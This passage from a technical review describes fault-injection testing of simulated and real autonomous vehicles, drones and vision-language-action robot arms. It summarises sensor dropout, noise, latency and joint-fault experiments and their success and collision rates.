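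An injector can also target the driving software's internal channels. *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting* (2025) gives an example from autonomous racing, in which a simulated car at 270 km/h comes up behind an opponent at 220 km/h. As the overtaking manoeuvre begins, the injector removes all satellite-positioning and optical-sensor readings. It also delays the inertial data and a position estimate that the software has calculated from LiDAR and inertial data. The position estimate arrives 100 milliseconds late in one version, during which the car travels 7.5 metres, and 500 milliseconds late in another, during which it travels 37.5 metres. To find the limit for that manoeuvre, testers can increase the severity of the faults until the car crashes.

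Injecting faults into the object list is simple because the simulator already records where every object is. As *CoPEM* (2022) explains, the injector removes some objects from that true list or changes their positions, so no program has to render or interpret an image. *SUFI* (Maleki and Sangchoolie, 2021) simplified the test further with SUMO, a traffic simulator that calculates each car's movement from formulas. One of its faults alters the gap and the speed that a driver-assistance model estimates when following another car. At the lowest setting, a real gap of 20 metres is estimated as 35, and the estimated speed is 3 metres per second too high. The design included 42,260 experiments, far more than most teams could run with rendered sensor data. The results apply to real cars only as far as SUMO's driving formulas resemble real driver-assistance software.

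The choice of where to inject a fault matters most when one sensor can compensate for another. If mud hides a pedestrian from the van's camera, the LiDAR may still detect them. Injecting the fault on the message channel tests whether the perception software keeps the pedestrian in its object list. Injecting it into the object list skips that test, because the tester removes the pedestrian directly.

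### Silent and noisy sensors in Autoware

Matos and colleagues injected faults on the message channel. The simulated vehicle, also a van, drove through a CARLA town with five places where a fault could start: the straight road at the beginning, a stop sign, a right turn, a pedestrian crossing and an intersection without traffic lights. They tested five signals: the LiDAR, the satellite-positioning receiver and three from the inertial measurement unit, which senses the vehicle's own motion. Those three were the gyroscope (rate of turning), the accelerometer and the calculated orientation.

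Each signal either stopped or became very noisy, and the fault lasted until the end of the run. Five signals, two fault types and five starting places gave 50 runs. For the LiDAR noise fault, the injector shifted each coordinate of every point by 2 to 10 percent of the point's distance, or 0.4 to 2 metres for a wall 20 metres away. The inertial signals deviated by 5 to 50 percent. The satellite positioning noise had a standard deviation of 0.0002 degrees, which is about 22 metres of latitude, since a degree of latitude is about 111 kilometres. Matos and colleagues give the distance as about 10 metres, so the test was harsher than they describe.

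They also made 25 reference runs, one for each signal and starting place, with noise inside the sensors' normal limits. The van completed all 25. The table shows the outcomes of the 50 fault runs. A timeout means the van failed to arrive within three minutes but neither crashed nor left its lane.

| Signal | Silent (5 runs) | Severe noise (5 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR | 5 collisions | 5 timeouts |
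| Gyroscope | 5 completed | 3 collisions, 1 lane departure, 1 timeout |
| Accelerometer | 5 completed | 5 completed |
| Orientation | 5 completed | 5 completed |
| Satellite positioning | 5 completed | 5 completed |

Losing the LiDAR completely was more dangerous than receiving bad data from it. With severe noise the van stopped, but with no data it kept driving until it hit a vehicle or a pedestrian. For the gyroscope, bad data was more dangerous than no data. Matos and colleagues attribute this to how Autoware finds its position. It matches each LiDAR scan to a stored map and combines the result with the other signals in a Kalman filter, which weighs measurements against a prediction. If gyroscope readings are missing, the filter relies on the next map match, but it still uses noisy readings, which make the estimated heading wrong between matches.

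The same design explains why satellite faults did no harm. In a town full of buildings, the position estimate relied mostly on matching LiDAR data to the map, and the satellite signal served mainly as a starting point. Matos and colleagues caution that satellite positioning can matter more on an open highway, where the LiDAR has little to match.

The LiDAR collisions happened partly because the test vehicle had no other sensor that could detect a pedestrian once the LiDAR went silent. The researchers had left out the camera because it did not work in their version of Autoware, and the system under test had no radar. A silent LiDAR in these tests stops sending messages, whereas in the toolkit by Possenti and colleagues it sends an empty scan, which driving software might handle quite differently.

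Because the results for gyroscope noise varied, Matos and colleagues repeated that fault five more times at each starting place. The 25 extra runs ended in 14 collisions, 6 timeouts and 5 lane departures. Faults that began on the first straight road produced all three outcomes, so a single run would not reliably show how the van fails. They ran every other combination only once. All ten satellite-fault runs succeeded, but even if they count as repeats of one test, the true failure rate could be as high as about 26 percent (at 95 percent confidence).

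The 50 runs may also contain fewer distinct faults than they appear to in the table. As described, a silent failure stops the whole inertial data stream, which carries the gyroscope, accelerometer and orientation readings together. If so, the 15 silent inertial runs repeated one fault under three names. The starting places overlap too, because a permanent fault that begins on the first straight road is still active at the pedestrian crossing.

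In the published peer reviews of the paper by Matos and colleagues, one reviewer asked for a comparison with real data and objected to the use of a single Gaussian distribution for all kinds of measurement error. The reviewer also noted that the findings about LiDAR and gyroscope faults depend on the driving software under test, not on the injection framework. Matos and colleagues agreed that comparison with real data was important but left it for later work. They reworded their conclusions to refer to the tested configuration of Autoware and called the Gaussian noise a first simplification. Real satellite positioning errors can be large and persistent when signals bounce off buildings, and a filter cannot average them out as it can random noise around the true position.

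### Injecting false perceptions

Nascimento and colleagues' framework, first released in October 2025, injects faults into the object list that perception passes to control. They call a false perception a "hallucination", whether a cracked lens, an overloaded processor or a badly trained detector caused it. Because the framework changes the object list directly, the tester doesn't need to model any of those causes.

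Their simulated car had to cross a one-way street on which five cars with right of way approached at up to 54 km/h. The software ran in a loop of about 14.5 milliseconds, looking for a gap in the traffic and adjusting the car's speed to reach the junction during that gap. The framework could distort the list in six ways:

- **Missed detection:** one of the first three crossing cars disappears.
- **Phantom:** a car that does not exist appears.
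- **Blind region:** all cars within a strip 40, 50 or 60 degrees wide disappear.
- **Angular drift:** every car appears rotated by 5 to 25 degrees to the left or right.
- **Linear drift:** every car's distance from the junction changes by the same random percentage, up to 100 percent either way.
- **Latency:** the list arrives 20 or 40 cycles late, or about 0.29 or 0.58 seconds.

Each hallucination had a probability of 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50 percent. In "intermittent" runs, the program drew a new random number in every cycle. In "permanent" runs, it drew once at the start, and the hallucination then lasted for the whole run or never appeared. Combining all the settings gave 200 conditions of about 50 runs each, which were compared with the undisturbed runs. Ordinary sensor error stayed on throughout. A laptop with 8 GB of memory ran all 18,356 simulations, which shows that injecting faults at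 this point takes little computing power.

The table gives the odds of a collision relative to the undisturbed runs, in which about one in a hundred crossings ended in a crash.

| Hallucination | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | 5.20 | 3.91 to 6.88 |
| Blind region | 4.92 | 3.69 to 6.54 |
| Angular drift | 2.52 | 1.94 to 3.27 |
| Phantom | 2.23 | 1.53 to 3.17 |
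| Latency | 1.81 | 1.11 to 2.81 |
| Linear drift | 1.46 | 0.68 to 2.74 |

The effects behind these averages varied widely. A 25-degree rotation to the right multiplied the odds by 7.23, but no rotation to the left had a significant effect. Nascimento and colleagues attribute the difference to the scenario's layout, in which traffic came only from the left. Hiding or inventing the first car raised the odds sixfold, while doing the same with the third car cut them to about a quarter. A delay of 0.29 seconds made no significant difference, but a delay of 0.58 seconds, in which a crossing car at 54 km/h travels almost nine metres, tripled the odds.

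The odds of a collision also rose with the probability of a hallucination. They were no different from normal at 1 and 5 percent, but were 8.53 times the normal odds at 50 percent. This is what one would expect if the hallucinations caused the crashes.

The closest distance to another car does not follow this pattern. It averaged 8.62 metres in the undisturbed runs and fell by 1.62 metres at a hallucination probability of 1 percent and by 1.77 metres at 50 percent. Making hallucinations fifty times as likely therefore reduced the distance by only another 0.15 metres.

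Hallucinations cannot explain the whole fall in distance in the permanent runs. Only about 18 percent of these runs, averaged over the five probabilities, should have contained a hallucination, yet the average distance across all of them fell by 1.73 metres. To account for that, the runs with a hallucination would have had to lose about 9.5 metres each on average, more than the 8.62 metres available. Something else probably differed between the two sets of runs, perhaps the extra computing time that the injector added to a real-time loop. The finding that linear drift is harmful rests on distance alone, so it is doubtful too. Nascimento and colleagues recommend that future studies report how often each fault actually occurred.

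The collision odds ratio of 5.20 for missed detections probably understates the danger of an actual miss, because it includes many runs in which the software never missed a car.

### Where the false perceptions come from

Injecting hallucinations lets a tester compare different sensor faults by the perception errors they cause. A loose camera bracket and a loose LiDAR bracket can both make a car appear in the wrong direction, and the planner receives the same false position. A tester can also study an error before anyone knows which fault might cause it, or compare two planners on the same set of errors. The method requires an object list, so it cannot be used on end-to-end systems.

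The table puts the outcomes on a common scale, but not the severity of the faults. Missed detections look almost three times as harmful as latency, but the longest delay tested was 0.58 seconds, and delays of two seconds might have changed the order. A 25-degree rotation is also far larger than the few degrees that a shifted bracket might cause. To rank real faults, a tester would need to know how large an error each one produces and how often.

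The tester also has to know how long the errors last. In the intermittent runs, a car with a 50 percent chance of disappearing in each cycle flickers in and out of the list. The chance that it stays hidden for 20 cycles in a row, or 0.29 seconds, is about one in a million. Mud on a lens could hide the same car for several seconds. Both errors might remove the car from half of all lists, but a planner can bridge a gap of a few milliseconds much more easily than one of several seconds.

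Piazzoni and colleagues measured such errors instead of choosing them. They ran the perception software of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, on nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 recorded street scenes in which people had marked the true position of every object. They compared the software's object list with the marked positions and used the differences to build an error model. The model has separate error rates for each zone around the car and for four visibility levels, since software often misses distant or half-hidden objects. Its chance of detecting an object also depends on whether it detected that object a moment earlier, so misses can last a realistic time.

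Researchers built one model from the front camera alone, one from LiDAR alone and one from camera, LiDAR and radar together, and ran each in a simulated car 500 times per scenario. In one scenario, a pedestrian stepped into the road. The car came within a metre of the pedestrian in 99.2 percent of runs with the camera model and in none with the other two. The camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the others, but located the pedestrian so inaccurately that the planner did not predict the collision. A tester who simulated a poor camera mainly through missed detections would therefore have injected the wrong error.

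A model built from measured errors also has limits. People labeled the nuScenes scenes only twice a second, so the model cannot learn how errors change within half a second. It starts from objects that really exist, and Nascimento and colleagues note that such models may therefore be unable to produce phantom objects. It also treats objects one at a time, whereas a blinded camera can miss everyone on a crossing at once. Most importantly for fault injection, the recordings came from ordinary drives, not from cars with cracked lenses or failing lasers.

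Testers could partly fill that last gap by adding mud or a crack to the recordings and measuring the perception software's errors, though the results would be only as good as the model of the fault. Piazzoni and colleagues set a demanding condition for such substitutes: the vehicle must behave much as it would with the real sensors and perception software. Properly checking a model built from real recordings requires physical tests. The check is easier within a simulator, because a tester can run the same drive twice, once with mud on the simulated camera images and once with the corresponding errors in the object list. If the vehicle brakes at the same point in both, the tester has some grounds for using the object-list method, which needs less computation, for the next thousand runs.

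## Drones and robots: faults in position, motion, touch and actuation

The simulated van that Matos and colleagues tested could operate without its gyroscope, and a van that loses track of its position can brake and stand still. A quadcopter has neither option, because it stays level only while its flight controller measures the body's rotation and adjusts the motors hundreds of times a second. With wrong measurements, it can tip over almost at once. A two-legged robot has the same problem while walking. A robot arm bolted to a table can stop where it is, but by then it may have dropped a glass or pressed against somebody's hand.

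These machines also rely more on sensors that measure the machine itself. A drone has accelerometers, gyroscopes, a barometer for height and a satellite receiver for position. A robot arm has an encoder in each joint to measure its angle, and sometimes force sensors in the wrist or fingers.

### From a wrong reading to the motors

Most drones combine their sensor readings in an extended Kalman filter, which is related to the filter in Autoware. In PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, this filter requires inertial data, while the other sensors are optional, according to *UAV-SEAD* (2026), a dataset of drone flights with estimation errors. The filter uses the inertial readings to predict the drone's new position, speed and attitude (its tilt and heading). It then compares the prediction with another measurement, such as a satellite fix, and moves the estimate part of the way towards that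 measurement. The controller compares this estimate with the planned path and sets the motor speeds.

Suppose the forward accelerometer always reads too high by an amount b. The filter adds up acceleration to get speed, so after t seconds the speed estimate is wrong by bt. It adds up speed to get position, so the position error grows as ½bt². The table shows this error for a bias of 0.1 m/s², about a hundredth of gravity, when no other sensor corrects it. The last column shows a drift, a bias that starts at zero and keeps growing.

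| Time without correction | Constant bias of 0.1 m/s² | Bias growing by 0.01 m/s² every second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 0.2 m | 0.01 m |
| 10 s | 5 m | 1.7 m |
| 30 s | 45 m | 45 m |

*Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting* notes that inertial units sometimes power up with a significant bias of this kind. Satellite fixes normally keep the resulting position error small. The filter on the drone in *LIVE-RIS* (2026) received five position measurements a second, and the constant bias adds only 2 millimetres of error between measurements. If the fixes stop for ten seconds, the estimate ends up 5 metres too far forward. The controller then holds the drone 5 metres short of its target, while the flight log shows it in the right place. A tester who injects only the bias may therefore see no effect, and should also try it with the satellite signal missing.

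Gyroscope errors grow faster. An uncorrected bias of 1 degree per second makes the estimated tilt wrong by 10 degrees after ten seconds. The controller keeps the estimated attitude level, so the real drone tilts and part of its thrust pushes it sideways. After those ten seconds, it would be almost 29 metres off course.

The effect of a freeze depends on when it happens. In steady flight a gyroscope reads close to zero, so a frozen reading looks normal until a gust tips the drone and the reading doesn't change. If the reading freezes during a turn at 30 degrees per second, the controller keeps countering a rotation that never seems to stop, and can spin the drone the other way.

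A dropout leaves the filter with no data for its predictions, so many autopilots have spare sensors. The *LIVE-RIS* drone has three inertial units and runs a separate filter for each, switching to another filter when the uncertainty in the current one becomes too large. Two units share a temperature-controlled board that isolates them from vibration, and the third is mounted directly on the flight controller. Switching is much less helpful when the same heat or software error affects all three units than when only one breaks.

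A wrong satellite position, whether from a faulty receiver or a spoofed signal, enters the position estimate at the filter's correction step. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025) gives the resulting shift as the error multiplied by the filter's gain. With a gain of 0.1, a 10-metre error moves the estimate by 1 metre at the first fix, and repeated fixes bring the shift close to the full 10 metres. Filters can reject a sudden jump as implausible, but a slow drift looks much like ordinary movement.

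### Triggering failures in PX4

Testers often run the PX4 autopilot with Gazebo, a simulator that calculates the drone's motion and sensor readings. To freeze the first gyroscope's reading, they type `failure gyro stuck -i 1` into the autopilot's console or have a script send the equivalent command. The table gives the effects on inertial sensors listed in *System Failure Injection*, part of the PX4 documentation.

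| Failure type | Effect on a gyroscope or accelerometer |
|---|---|
| `off` | no readings |
| `stuck` | the same reading again and again |
| `wrong` | a constant bias |
| `garbage` | random noise on top of the real reading |
| `drift` | a bias that grows every second |

The same commands work on real drones with suitable firmware. In the development version, a pilot can start a failure with a switch on the remote control and end it by switching back.

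The failure types mean different things for other components. For a satellite receiver, `wrong` changes the reported fix quality or jamming status but not the position, so it can't be used to test a false position. For a motor, `off` stops it and reports the failure to the software that divides thrust among the motors, so the software can compensate for one lost motor. The `wrong` type also stops the motor but doesn't report the failure, as can happen when the motor's electronics send no feedback, so a drone that survives `off` may still crash with `wrong`.

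PX4 can also accept a command that has no effect in the chosen environment. On real hardware, for example, it accepts a command to fail the airspeed sensor, but the readings don't change. The drone then flies normally, so the test appears to show that it tolerates the fault. Testers should check the recorded sensor data before they count such a flight.

PX4's *Failure Injection* documentation for an earlier release warned that many failure types were not broadly implemented. The bias, noise and drift options for inertial sensors first appeared in the development version. The same command may therefore produce different results in different releases.

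Actuators can also fail gradually. In *Fault Injection, Detection and Treatment in Simulated Autonomous Vehicles*, Garrido, Ferreira and colleagues (2020) cut the engine power of a simulated twin-engine aircraft, either at once or over 30 or 60 seconds. Their detector was designed to detect sudden changes in propeller speed and might miss a slow decline, so they added an alarm for any speed below 300 revolutions per minute.

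### A campaign of 840 faulty flights

Khan, Ivaki and Madeira (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study on Drones Resilience*, built their own fault injector into PX4 and tested it in Gazebo on ten delivery-style missions over a simulated Valencia, at speeds from 5 to 25 km/h. Each fault began 90 seconds after take-off and lasted 2, 5, 10 or 30 seconds. They ran every combination of mission, duration, target (accelerometer, gyroscope or both) and seven kinds of false reading, for a total of 840 faulty flights, plus ten reference runs.

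All ten reference runs reached their destination, but only 120 of the flights with faults did. Each figure below is the percentage of flights, out of 40, that completed the mission.

| Injected reading | Accelerometer | Gyroscope | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 67.5 | 40 | 2.5 |
| Added noise | 60 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Frozen value | 42.5 | 15 | 0 |
| Random values | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Random constant | 2.5 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
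| Lowest possible value | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest possible value | 2.5 | 2.5 | 17.5 |

Gyroscope faults were more harmful overall, with 12.5 percent of flights completed, compared with about 26 percent for accelerometer faults. A gyroscope reading of zero did the least harm of the gyroscope faults, probably because a drone in straight flight hardly rotates, so zero is nearly correct. The highest value did less harm in both sensors together than in either one alone, which is harder to explain. Chance may have played a part, because each combination of mission, fault and duration ran only once.

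Two-second faults caused 80 percent of the missions to fail, and 30-second faults about 90 percent. The duration had a larger effect on how the failed flights ended. After two-second faults, 73 percent of the failed flights crashed, and in the rest the autopilot activated its failsafe, an emergency response such as landing. After 30-second faults, only 34 percent of the failed flights crashed. The shorter faults caused nearly twice as many crashes, about 123 in 210 flights compared with 64 in 210. The failsafe needed at least 1.9 seconds to activate, so a short fault may have destabilized the drone and ended before the failsafe could respond.

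Khan and colleagues assumed that a fault affected all the redundant sensors, so the completion rates don't apply to a drone that can switch to a working spare. They also represented bias and drift as random noise, which a filter can largely average out, so their results provide little evidence about small, persistent biases.

Counting completed missions also fails to distinguish an emergency landing from a crash. *Sensor Deprivation Attacks for Stealthy UAV Manipulation* (2024) describes simulated flights with ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, in which the inertial data became unusable for one second at an altitude of 50 metres. The failsafe landed the drone safely in all 11 flights when the sensor delivered stale data. When the sensor delivered default values, the failsafe also activated, but the drone crashed every time. Khan and colleagues would have scored all these flights as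 incomplete.

Real flights with deliberate faults are scarcer. *RflyMAD* (2023), a public dataset covering 11 fault types in multicopters, has 5,629 flights. Of these, 497 used real aircraft, and the rest are split equally between SiL and HiL simulation.

### Robots that act on images and instructions

Many recent robot arms run on a vision-language-action model, a learned policy that turns camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" into movements. Usually one camera faces the scene and another is mounted on the robot's wrist. Many policies also receive proprioception, the robot's readings of its own body, such as joint angles, hand position and gripper opening. *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (2026) explains that policies handle these readings differently. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 receives them as text in its prompt, while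 NVIDIA's GR00T N1 feeds them directly to the part of the model that generates movements.

If a robot's shoulder encoder is off by one degree, a hand 80 centimetres from the shoulder will be about 1.4 centimetres from where the software places it, enough to miss the handle of a mug. A force sensor that reads 5 newtons too low could make a gripper squeeze with 15 newtons instead of 10. The experiments below do not test faults in touch sensing, because their policies take no force readings.

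Most of the experiments use LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and five of them cover the main kinds of disturbance. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) blacked out or froze one camera. *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (Jo, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) locked joints, limited their range or increased their friction. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied 17 disturbances to images, commands, surroundings and instructions. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changed the robot's hardware set-up, and *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mainly changed the scene and the robot's starting position. The table gives percentage success rates in simulation.

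| Disturbance | Type of test | Policy | Without | With | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene camera black | fault | π0.5 | 95.3 | 23.3 | Suh and colleagues |
| Scene camera frozen | fault | π0.5 | 95.3 | 2.7 | Suh and colleagues |
| Wrist camera black | fault | π0.5 | 95.3 | 21.3 | Suh and colleagues |
| Wrist camera frozen | fault | π0.5 | 95.3 | 0.0 | Suh and colleagues |
| Dead pixels | fault | π0 | 96.0 | 20.8 | Guo and colleagues |
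| Constant offset in commands | fault | π0 | 96.0 | 23.0 | Guo and colleagues |
| One joint locked, average of seven | fault | π0.5 | 96.6 | 48.4 | Jo and colleagues |
| Noise in reported hand position | fault | eight policies | 93.2 | 93.1 | Cui and colleagues |
| Control loop at 5 Hz instead of 20 | fault | eight policies | 93.2 | 15.3 | Cui and colleagues |
| New camera view | unfamiliar scene | OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | Fei and colleagues |
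| New starting pose | unfamiliar scene | OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 37.2 | Fei and colleagues |
| New lighting | unfamiliar scene | OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 85.8 | Fei and colleagues |

The tasks and severities differ between studies, so the table can't rank the disturbances by danger.

### Fault or unfamiliar scene

Only some of these experiments test component faults. A camera in a new position may work perfectly, but the policy has learned from images taken from a different position. Most of *LIBERO-Plus* tests unfamiliar conditions like this. Its image-noise test can represent a bad sensor, and Fei and colleagues also ran a true fault test with black frames. Three policies still succeeded in 43.0 to 67.3 percent of runs when only the scene camera was black, but success fell almost to zero when both cameras were black.

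A knocked camera could belong in either group. To test it as a fault, the tester would base the size of the shift on how far camera brackets actually slip, and preferably introduce it during a task. Cui and colleagues describe their camera shifts as hardware changes, but each shift lasts for a whole run, and they do not claim that even the smallest ones match measured drift.

Unfamiliar camera views still cause problems for newer policies. Six models in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) averaged 58 percent success with changed cameras. In *VersaCamVLA* (2026), π0.5 lost 16 percentage points at new camera positions, while a policy designed for varying camera set-ups lost less than one.

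Training for unfamiliar images doesn't necessarily help with faults that leave the images unchanged. Cui and colleagues compared OpenVLA-OFT, an open-source policy, with a version trained on the *LIBERO-Plus* disturbances. The extra training raised the success rate from 59.0 to 78.7 percent when the camera was moved. When a calibration error rotated every movement command, the success rate was 67.3 percent without the extra training and 66.3 percent with it.

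### Where the fault enters the robot

Noise in the reported hand position did no harm because it reached only the policy, which could still locate the arm in the images. The motor controller kept using the true joint angles. When Cui and colleagues added the same noise, at 2 centimetres, to the controller's position estimate, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 96 to 47 percent. A real encoder error would reach both the policy and the controller, so a tester who alters only the policy's input would greatly underestimate the error's effect.

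Other policies depend more on their body readings. *PredVLA* (2026) describes a very small policy, with under a million parameters, that was tested by replacing some of its observations with ones from unrelated runs. Replacing half of the visual observations lowered performance by less than 5 percentage points on each of three task sets. Replacing a quarter of the body readings lowered it by about 4 to 6 points on two of them and almost 50 on the third.

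A robot's readings of its own body (proprioception) can also matter more when a camera fails. Suh and colleagues blacked out the wrist camera after the gripper had closed. π0.5 then dropped the object in 4.0 percent of runs with proprioception and 28.7 percent without it. For GR00T, the figures were 6.7 and 42.7 percent.

Slowing the control loop made the arm overshoot. At the normal 20 Hz, the arm completes only about 17 percent of a requested movement before the next command arrives, so the policies have learned to request large movements. At 5 Hz, the arm completes about 64 percent, so the same requests move it too far. An overloaded computer could cause a similar error even if every sensor and motor worked.

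### Frozen images and stiff joints

Frozen images did more harm than black ones, but the effect was delayed. With a frozen wrist camera, the policies' movement commands stayed almost identical to normal ones for the first second. Between 2.5 and 4 seconds, the commands had almost nothing in common with normal ones, as the arm had moved but the policies were still responding to the old image.

Success rates understate the difference between frozen and black images. With π0.5 and a wrist-camera fault from the start, contact forces stayed above 100 newtons for at least a quarter of a second in 36 percent of frozen-image runs and in none of the black-image runs. The arm displaced other objects by more than 2 centimetres in 42.7 percent of frozen-image runs and 5.3 percent of black-image runs. A repair can raise the success rate but also cause the robot to displace objects more often. When Suh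 and colleagues replaced the model's internal representation of a black scene image with an average from normal images, success rose from 22.7 to 64.7 percent, but the share of runs with displaced objects doubled to 13.3 percent.

The 48.4 percent average for joint faults covers a wide range. π0.5 never succeeded with the second joint from the base locked, because the arm could hardly move up or down, but it succeeded in 86.9 percent of runs with the sixth joint locked. Some of these failures reflect the arm's limited reach more than the policy's ability, so Jo and colleagues also increased friction, which slows a joint without reducing its reach. With 300 times the simulator's normal friction in one joint, success still averaged only 55.1 percent. That multiplier is hard to relate to a worn gearbox because nobody measured one for comparison.

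They also released a locked joint partway through the task. The longer the joint had been locked, the less often the policy recovered, because the arm had moved into positions unlike those in the training data. A test with a temporary fault should therefore continue well after the fault ends.

### Tests on real arms

Suh and colleagues repeated the camera faults on a real WidowX arm tasked with putting a block in a bowl, with ten trials per condition. π0.5 succeeded in all ten normal trials, in nine with the scene camera black, in five with it frozen, and in none with either wrist-camera fault. In two of the nine successes with a black scene camera, the arm touched something it should not have. The wrist camera was again essential, but losing the scene camera did far less harm than in simulation. The arm and task also differed from those in simulation, so the gap can't be attributed to the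 simulator alone.

Jo and colleagues locked one of two joints on another WidowX model. They chose those two because faults in the other joints would have made the task nearly impossible or put the hardware at risk. With a joint locked, π0.5 failed every trial, although it had succeeded in every trial without a fault. When an added program corrected its movements, it succeeded in most trials with the joint still locked.

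Guo and colleagues disturbed the motor calibration and serial communication of a Fairino FR5 arm, changed the lighting, added objects, distorted the images and gave unclear spoken instructions. After training on 25 demonstrations of one task, the π0 model succeeded in every trial without disturbances and in 37.5 percent of trials with them. With 100 demonstrations, its success rate under disturbance rose to 65 percent. These figures cover unfamiliar scenes and instructions as well as faults, so they don't measure fault tolerance alone. The team left out the external pushes it had used in simulation because they could have damaged the robot.

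*Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) tested only unfamiliar views on a real robot. With the camera in positions absent from training, a policy trained on several other views completed a headphone-stand task in 5 of 30 trials, while a version trained to choose consistent movements across views completed it in 14. The task needs precise alignment, and depth is hard to judge from a new angle even when the camera has no fault.

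## Testing the machine's real computer against a simulated world

In the simulations by Cui and colleagues, robot arms failed most of their tasks when the control loop ran too slowly. The researchers chose that slowdown, but on a real machine it would come from the onboard computer, which is usually less powerful than the workstation on which engineers develop the software. Hardware-in-the-loop (HiL) testing lets that computer's delays and memory errors affect the simulated drive.

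### What a workstation hides

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm*, removed the advantage that slow software has in CARLA's synchronous mode, where the virtual world waits for it. They timed the software on every frame and let the world run on while the car kept its last command. The number of skipped updates is

n = max(0, int(t/Δt) − 1),

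where t is the computing time, Δt is the simulator's time step (normally 0.05 seconds) and "int" drops the fraction. If the software needs 0.13 seconds, t/Δt is 2.6, so n is 1 and the car keeps its command for two steps, or 0.1 seconds. The rounding is lenient. It ignores the last 0.03 seconds, and it skips no updates at all for computing times below 0.1 seconds.

Even so, the driving score of VAD, a learned driving system, fell from 42.35 in the standard benchmark to 31.92. (The score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for violations, and 100 is perfect.) Another system, UniAD, scored 33.50 at a steady 2 frames a second but only 30.69 at an average of 2.31, because a few frames were very slow. Some were slow because of a path-correction routine that takes more than 150 milliseconds and runs only when the software detects a possible collision. UniAD was therefore often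 slowest with an obstacle ahead. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) recommends reporting worst-case delays and the 95th or 99th percentile, because averages don't show such frames.

The effect of a delay depends on the driving system. In *SWIFT*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) delivered their own system's commands late in CARLA. The system scored 80.30 under the standard protocol, 75.62 with a delay of 100 milliseconds, 50.24 with 500 milliseconds and 11.32 with one second. When Ji and colleagues slowed UniAD from 20 updates a second to one, its score fell only from 39.53 to 32.85. Testers therefore cannot apply one system's latency limit to another, although UniAD started from a lower score and fewer updates are not quite the same disturbance as late commands.

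Ji and colleagues measured computing times on a server with powerful desktop graphics cards, so their results don't show how long a vehicle's own computer would take. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026) reports irregular delays of 5 to 20 milliseconds on small onboard computers of NVIDIA's Jetson class when the operating system runs other tasks. A controller that runs 100 times a second has 10 milliseconds per cycle, so a 20-millisecond delay would take up two cycles. A burst of LiDAR data can also delay the camera images, which in turn delays the planner and finally the braking command.

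Some protective measures exist only in hardware, such as a spare circuit that takes over when the first one fails. According to *Fault Injection Testing MIL*, a guide from the automotive standards body ASAM, engineers can test these only with the hardware in the loop (HiL). For software measures, the guide recommends starting with a model of the function on an ordinary computer, which can test hundreds of faults a minute. HiL tests are far slower because the real computer has to run in real time.

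### The ADDT rig

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *ADDT*, describe a complete HiL rig for fault injection, the Autonomous Driving Digital Twin. Yuan and Kurdahi later used the same rig for *FaultGene*. One run proceeds as follows:

1. A workstation runs CARLA. A scenario file sets the road, the other vehicles, their speeds and the gaps between them for one of three manoeuvres: following a vehicle, taking a sharp bend or overtaking.
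2. The simulator renders the camera images. The injector can delay or drop them, or alter the stored position and angle of a camera.
3. The images travel over Ethernet to a Jetson AGX Xavier, an embedded NVIDIA board, which can process six small or three larger images ten times a second.
4. On the board, a perception program converts the images into a bird's-eye view of nearby objects, a planner picks a path and a controller sends out 100 commands a second. The injector can flip bits in the values that the processor or the graphics chip is working on.
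5. The commands return to the workstation, which moves the virtual car and renders the next images. The run counts as a failure if the car leaves its lane or hits another vehicle.

The injector drops a frame by changing the frame's timestamp. The perception program accepts images that arrive slightly out of order but discards those that are too late, so a large enough delay causes a lost frame. This tolerance varies between programs, so another program might still use the old image after the same delay.

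To imitate a knocked camera, the injector changes the stored record of the camera's pose but not the image. The software then places objects in the wrong direction, as it would after a real knock. A real tilt would also change which part of the road the camera sees, and might push a nearby car out of the frame. Yu and colleagues tested shifts of up to ten degrees, with 100 trials at each level. Errors in the detected positions grew with the angle and were larger for distant objects. The trials measured only perception, so they don't show how often a shifted camera would cause a crash.

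The rig also revealed a delay that nobody had injected. Yu and colleagues treat 100 milliseconds as the longest acceptable time between sensing an event and acting on it. With more than 40 objects in view, the board consistently took longer. The real street recordings they used for comparison contained too few objects to reach this limit, but in the simulator they could add as many as they wanted.

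### Lost camera frames

The table shows the percentage of successful runs for the modular driving system as the share of lost camera frames rises.

| Manoeuvre | 1% lost | 2% lost | 5% lost | 10% lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle following | 99.58 | 99.58 | 97.92 | 94.16 |
| Sharp bend | 100 | 99.58 | 96.25 | 88.75 |
| Overtaking | 97.08 | 87.50 | 73.75 | 54.58 |

All of these percentages fit 240 runs per cell. If that was the number, failures rose from 1 to 14 while following a vehicle and from 7 to 109 while overtaking. The differences at 10 percent are much too large to be chance. Yu and colleagues attribute the sensitivity of overtaking to fast-changing situations and the need for timely reactions. A car following another at a steady distance can use a slightly old picture with little harm, but one pulling out needs to know where the neighbouring vehicles are now.

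The results don't report any runs without lost frames, so some of the overtaking failures at 1 percent may be unrelated to the camera.

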